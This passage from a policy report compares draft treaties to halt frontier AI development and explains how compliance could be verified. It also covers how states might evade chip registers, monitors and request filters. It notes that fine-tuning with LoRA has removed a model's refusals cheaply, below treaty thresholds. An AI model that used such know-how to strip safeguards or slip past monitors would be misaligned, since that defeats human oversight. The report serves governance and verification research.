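Miotti's proposed treaty would rely on states to report their own large concentrations of chips, and would leave the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations. Members would settle disputes by negotiation and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty specifies no penalties for violations. Scholefield and colleagues also leave enforcement to the member states.

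In the Scher agreement, a state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They could use these against any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had withdrawn or never signed. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

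This procedure has a serious flaw. The council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement explicitly allows. In the version with 15 council members, a majority could order the inspection.

The clause on force also has a weak legal basis. A treaty generally can't bind a state that hasn't joined it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues claim self-defence, but lawyers disagree about when a state may strike before it is attacked, and many would not regard a training run as an attack. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or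 the United States could start a nuclear war, so each country might doubt the other's threat to use force.

A member could also break out quickly. On the drafters' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 989 trillion) ≈ 1 million seconds,

or less than 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they trust inspectors to notice a breakout in time. Members could also install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, though the draft does not require them.

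Some proposals rely more on rewards. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included a way to enforce them. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an organisation that would certify countries with adequate AI rules. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Scher agreement offers a similar reward, since normally only members could buy AI chips.

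A member could leave the Scher agreement after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms-control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its registered chips and its chip-making equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply voluntarily.

### How would a halt end?

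A permanent halt would give up any benefits of safe, more capable AI, so most proposed halts are temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None of them specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover how a single state can leave before that point.

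Finke expects governments to raise a compute limit in steps rather than remove it all at once. He judges possible conditions for doing so by four criteria, ranked here for an example in which China and the NATO countries sign:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Sovereignty: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, so it is less tempted to cheat.
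3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: states have used something similar successfully before.

If the treaty sets no condition for ending, its members can still end it by unanimous consent. This would be easy to verify, but one reluctant state could prolong the halt after the danger had passed. A fixed period is just as easy to verify and has more precedent. However, companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing for an enormous training run.

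States could also leave individually after extraordinary events, as many treaties allow. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build and members would need time to react if an outsider started one. Miotti requires six months. The Scher agreement instead sets a longer period to make leaving difficult and give the other members time to disable the departing state's chips.

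Another option is to let a council of experts decide when the risk is low enough. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks count, for example whether mass unemployment should weigh as much as loss of control. There would be less to argue about if the council ruled only on whether researchers had solved a particular list of problems, such as how to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a safety requirement. But it would be hard to choose the right list before anyone knew what the solutions looked like.

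Under the combination Finke recommends, the limit would last for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would specify at the end of that period when development could safely resume. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest question until it should be easier to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, because it originally ran for 25 years, after which its members extended it indefinitely.

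The Scher agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending the halt, including that researchers have reliably solved AI control problems for several years and that there is strong protection against misuse. The treaty text contains none of these conditions, and any change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt for its own advantage. Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty hardly needs an end date, since it would stop individual models rather than all development.

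### What would each draft do about a leaked model?

Miotti's ban on possession, transfer and use would apply to anyone in a member state who kept a leaked model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, although he doesn't mention leaks. Prosecutors would not have to show that the weights were protected by copyright or still a trade secret, and hosting sites would have a clear duty to remove them. The police would still have to find copies that fit on a portable drive. States would also have to prepare and test emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The treaty's example is cutting off API access, which would not affect leaked copies.

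The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no provision for a model that has already leaked, though its security audits might prevent a leak. Scholefield and colleagues separately recommend that companies report incidents in which AI causes harm. Under that recommendation, as under California's law, a theft that had not yet hurt anyone might go unreported.

Under MAGIC, new frontier models could leak from only one laboratory. But anyone who stole that laboratory's best model would have a model that no company could match, and a ban on development would not prohibit them from running it.

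The Scher agreement has no clause on leaked models either, and its other rules would barely affect one. It lets people use models that predate it, so running a stolen one would break national laws but not the agreement. Fine-tuning would usually escape supervision as well. Training Mistral Large 4 on 300 million tokens, far more than it normally takes to remove a model's refusals, would use

6 × 52 billion × 300 million ≈ 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

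less than a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring begins. The thief's hardware could stay off the register too. A server with eight H200s, which can run Large 4, has less memory than the 1,280 gigabytes above which registration becomes compulsory.

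## How could a treaty be verified, and what would a leaked model do to it?

Governments could verify compliance with a limit on large training runs using inspectors, cameras and a register of chips, if they gave one another enough access. Checking how people use an existing model is much harder, and after a leak nobody could say where all its copies were.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review dozens of methods and imagine the United States and China using them on each other. They assume that a cheating country could spend billions of dollars and would have its own chips to take apart. They want verification to make a forbidden training run take such a country more than 100 times as long.

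They also estimate how long each method would take to design and install. A "high" rating means no major technical obstacle remains, and "medium" means some invention is still needed. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume the world would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Finding and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could register new chips at the factory, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already sold are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Owners would have to declare these chips, and police and intelligence agencies would have to look for any left undeclared.

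At a declared data centre, inspectors could pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips, the owner has secretly removed 100, and the inspectors pick 300 numbers at random. Each missing chip has a 3% chance of being picked, so the chance of discovering the theft is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

If the owner had removed only 16 chips, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch large diversions but often miss small ones. Inspectors could cover the time between visits by installing cameras and watching everything that enters or leaves. American and Soviet inspectors did this at the gates of each other's missile factories in the late 1980s.

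Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A cheat can make a chip look more distant by delaying its reply. The best way to make it look closer is to extract the key and put it in another computer near the server. Existing chips may not protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

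Neither method finds a chip that nobody declared. Satellites can spot a huge new data centre, but a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so after three years the same computing power would need only

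6 ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 1.5 megawatts.

A state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 such sites and train one model across all of them. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors take the amount of material at a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The agency's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

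The same sum works for chips, and more exactly. A large plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten significant quantities, through a measurement error of 1%. Chips come in whole numbers. If a data centre started with 10,000, received 500, shipped 200 and now has 10,297, then

10,000 + 500 − 200 − 10,297 = 3 chips are missing.

Checking a developer's declared copies of a model's weights wouldn't reveal a stolen one. If the developer declares three copies and a spy makes a fourth, inspectors still find the declared three. They could confirm that a particular file is the declared model by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, but a matching hash doesn't show how many other copies exist.

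Chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material in two other ways. They leave no trace like the tiny particles of enriched uranium that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. A register that ignored small clusters would therefore miss more clusters capable of training such a model each year.

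The IAEA's history also shows the limits of checking only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The agency later gained wider rights to information and access, though only in states that accept them.

### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector who has found a chip must still learn what it is doing. The simplest way is to read the code, which needs no new technology but exposes the developer's secrets. In an emergency, both sides could switch off the chips and check that the building draws no power, but this would also stop every useful service running there. The other methods are meant to let permitted work continue while revealing less about it.

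One way to verify a treaty is to repeat part of a declared training run. The model's owner keeps the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the results match. Repeating a small random sample of these stretches is enough to make widespread lying risky. In 2023, Dami Choi and two colleagues tested methods of this kind on small language models, but nobody has shown that they work between hostile states on a frontier model.

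Honest records can also leave a gap between the computation declared for a training run and the computation the chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might use 1.5 × 10^25. If the owner only pretended to repeat them, the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for five runs at the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft US–China treaty.

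Another method divides the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. A group can still serve customers because text answers are small, and a link that carried 100 gigabytes a day could send about 25 billion tokens of text. To train one model together, however, groups normally have to exchange gradients, the corrections that each group calculates for the weights. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, at two bytes per parameter, one exchange would be 2.1 terabytes and would take three weeks over the same link. A large training run normally needs thousands of exchanges.

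Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if a treaty comes soon, because it needs little more than existing network equipment, cameras and inspectors. But researchers are developing ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and the slow link might also block pictures and video. The limit also does nothing about training inside one group. At the speed that the US–China draft assumes, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in

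10^24 ÷ (128 × 989 trillion) ≈ 7.9 million seconds,

or about three months. Groups of this size would suit a treaty that aimed at much larger runs. Under a cap of 10^24, they would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to watch them in some other way.

Sensors outside the chips could also measure power use and network traffic, which tend to follow different patterns in training and inference. In one illustration, chips run at 40% of their capacity during training and 20% during inference. A cheat could slow training to 20%, making it look like inference but take twice as long. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the pattern of an approved task, and returning only when the pattern changed. Earlier studies successfully classified computing tasks from such measurements, but nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

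The most ambitious proposal puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip and seals both in a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block the chip from connecting to others, and the parties could update its rules later. If the seal were strong enough, inspectors would not need to know where the chip was. Each side would first have to be certain that the other had not built a hidden flaw into the processor or the case.

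### People and intelligence agencies

Human sources can reveal what sensors miss, such as a project in an undeclared building. A treaty could let inspectors interview researchers in neutral places and could offer asylum to whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a state running a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and the families of those who talked might suffer unless the asylum covered them too.

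Intelligence agencies could look for unusual purchases, power connections and hiring. Arms-control treaties since the 1970s have protected some of this monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar equipment. The agencies would have fewer physical clues for AI. They could also raise a false alarm, as American and British intelligence did over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. That danger would be serious under the US–China draft, which allows military strikes as a last resort.

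A treaty needs a way to settle suspicions of violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right, so the precedent is untested in a real dispute.

The table gives the estimates by Scher and Thiergart of technical readiness and the time each method would need.

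| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections and watched exits | Declared chips that go missing | Chips that nobody declared | High, under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved to another region | Theft of a chip's secret key | High, 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False records of training | Needs a computing site that both sides trust | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
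| Slow links between groups of chips | Training across many groups | Training methods that exchange less data | High, under 1 year |
| Power and traffic patterns, with brief access to code | Work that differs from an approved task | Disguised work | High, under 2 years |
| Sealed processor beside each chip | Most forbidden uses of a chip | Hidden flaws or tampering | Medium, 2 to 5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Loyal or frightened staff | High, under 1 year |
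| Satellite pictures | Construction of data centres and power plants | Small sites look ordinary | High, under 1 year |

Verification methods that depend on people and access are mostly ready, but the ones that would best protect secrets need years of work. A treaty signed in a crisis would therefore have to rely at first on intrusive inspections, which governments are least likely to accept.

### Can anyone check a ban on research?

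The US–China draft would restrict some AI research as well as training, and limits on research are harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without registering them, so a small team could work on a forbidden idea without using a monitored chip.

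Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a treaty. Inspectors might work full time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could review a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, though someone would have to make sure the company had not tricked the system. The list also includes polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that they work for screening.

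One of the better ways to verify a treaty is to inspect the methods used in large, permitted training runs. Many innovations that work in a small experiment fail at scale, so a secret team would eventually want more chips to test its methods at that scale. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors might notice an unpublished method. This would not catch a state that had enough secret chips for the large run too.

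A legal ban would also discourage people from attempting frontier research. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The drop would depend heavily on whether researchers expected to be caught. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and warns that governments could misuse some verification methods for political repression.

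### Inspectors can leak secrets too

An inspector who reads training code learns how a rival builds its models. To repeat a training run, a verifier also needs the data, the settings and the checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in training is almost a finished model, so the records used to verify a developer's honesty would be an attractive target for theft.

The main proposed remedy is a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, that both sides trust to repeat the work in private and report only whether the declaration was true. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Both sides would have to trust its chips, which would probably be designed in America and made in Taiwan, so China might suspect a hidden flaw. Processors with openly published designs are easier to check but far slower. Scher and Thiergart mention that several layers of ordinary security might make up for untrusted chips, but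 both sides would still have to agree that the layers were enough.

Confidential computing could let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights. The hardware's signed report could also show that the tested model was the one in use. Gekker and colleagues rank wider use of confidential computing fourth among their priorities for AI security. But the technology is vulnerable to physical access, which matters even more for a treaty, because a government inspecting a rival's model would be relying on a machine that the rival could take apart at leisure. The sealed processor is meant to solve this, but its design is at an early stage.

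A cruder remedy is to let inspectors read the code and then restrict their contact with home. They might live at the site until what they had learned was out of date. This could take months or a couple of years if AI kept advancing quickly, but if a treaty stopped progress, the secrets would stay valuable for much longer, and there would be reason to keep the inspectors there for longer too.

Nuclear states face the same difficulty with warheads, whose designs they can't show to inspectors. In a project begun in 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device that measures an object's radiation inside a closed system and shows only a green or red light. They tested prototypes, but no arms-control treaty has relied on such a device to confirm that an object is a warhead. AI inspectors would need a similar yes-or-no answer about a much more complicated object.

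Governments could build AI data centres away from military bases and sensitive computers, so that inspectors' visits would expose as little as possible. This precaution would cost little if they took it early.

### Why a training limit misses fine-tuning

Even perfect verification of large training runs would not show what people do with a stolen model. Suppose a thief obtains one that uses 49 billion parameters at each step, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4, and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens about hacking. The training takes roughly

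6 × 49 billion × 1 billion ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is far below every limit in the draft treaties that set one.

| Limit | FLOP | How many times larger than the thief's run |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required (Miotti) | 10^21 | 3.4 |
| Monitoring begins (US–China draft) | 10^22 | 34 |
| Ban on further training of an existing model (US–China draft) | 10^23 | 340 |
| Ban on training (both drafts) | 10^24 | 3,400 |

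At the speed the US–China draft assumes, a server with eight H100s or H200s would finish in about ten hours, at a cost of about $260 at $25 an hour. Real training runs more slowly, but even several times that cost would be trivial. The thief could use 34 billion tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than computation. Ordinary training often needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores extra numbers for each one. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or about 15 eight-chip servers, and the draft would require a cluster that large to be registered. But a thief can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Simon Lermen and his colleagues used it to remove the refusals from Llama 2. With compressed weights, LoRA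 could make one or two servers enough for the trillion-parameter model. One server with eight H200s falls just below the draft's limit for registration.

A threshold low enough to cover this run would add to the number of ordinary projects the draft already burdens, and enforcing it would still depend on someone noticing the server. A training limit is designed to stop people from creating a more capable model, which the thief already has.

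### Keeping every copy in a known place

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and only a few organisations can carry one out, but a finished model can run in many places at once. To verify how people use it, inspectors must know about every running copy and check that the agreed safeguards apply to each. One unknown copy is enough to defeat the system, since whoever has it can use it for whatever the safeguards are meant to prevent.

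Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest confining the weights to the data centre where the developer trained the model, or to a few declared sites. The other party could help watch the exits and network traffic. A slow outside link, like the kind that prevents training across groups, would also slow theft of the weights. Scher and Thiergart rate the technical readiness of confinement as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

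Inside such a site, an approved filter could check requests and answers for forbidden work. It would not have to be very good. If it recognised only one forbidden request in 20, it would still catch at least one in a series of 100 with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

A cheater who studied the filter might evade it every time, so its designers would have to hide how it works. Human inspectors would also need to review the requests it flagged, which could contain secrets.

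Confining a model under a treaty requires more than ordinary security. A developer normally tries to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing the weights, and even RAND's highest security level, SL5, assumes that the owner wants to protect them. Under a treaty, the developer or its government might secretly copy the weights. The other party would need a way to check that neither had done so, without learning enough about the defences to steal the model.

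Inspectors would also have to arrive early. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA could use old production records to judge whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium, because its plants could have made only a limited amount. Nothing comparable limits how many copies of its weights a developer could have made before inspections began. Confinement would therefore be most convincing for models trained under supervision from the start. It would be inconvenient for models that now run in many cloud data centres to serve customers, and it is useless for open-weight models.

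Scher and Thiergart describe a way to reduce the number of sites that need monitoring. Most of a model would run on ordinary chips, but one small, essential part would run only in a monitored data centre. A thief who copied the rest would have an incomplete model, though a skilled team might train a replacement for the missing part.

### After a leak

If a confined model leaked, inspectors could still count chips and check large training runs, so the treaty could still prevent the next model from being trained. But inspectors could no longer claim to know of every copy of the leaked model. Each government might suspect the other of having a copy, and neither could prove that it didn't. A government that had complied with the treaty might then decide to steal or keep a copy as insurance.

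The remaining option is to control hardware. Inspectors could require monitored chips to run only approved models, which would keep the stolen model out of declared data centres. Scher notes that similar restrictions on films and software have a poor record. Even if the restriction worked, the thief could still use unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart think controlling such use would be very difficult even if the model needed more than 64 advanced chips, and probably impossible if it ran on consumer hardware. A model that fits on eight advanced chips is closer to the consumer hardware case, though chip controls would still limit how many copies a thief could run.

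A stolen model would do the most damage if it could do AI research. Today a secret project needs skilled people, and one of them may talk to an inspector or ask for asylum. According to Scher, once AI systems can do the work, a project would need only computing power. A state with stolen weights and a hidden data centre could then continue forbidden research with very few human witnesses. Whistleblowing and interviews, the verification methods most ready for use today, would lose much of their value.

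Inspectors might notice the result if the state later released or used a surprisingly capable model. But they could not easily tell whether it came from secret research, a secret training run or theft, and the other parties might respond very differently to each.
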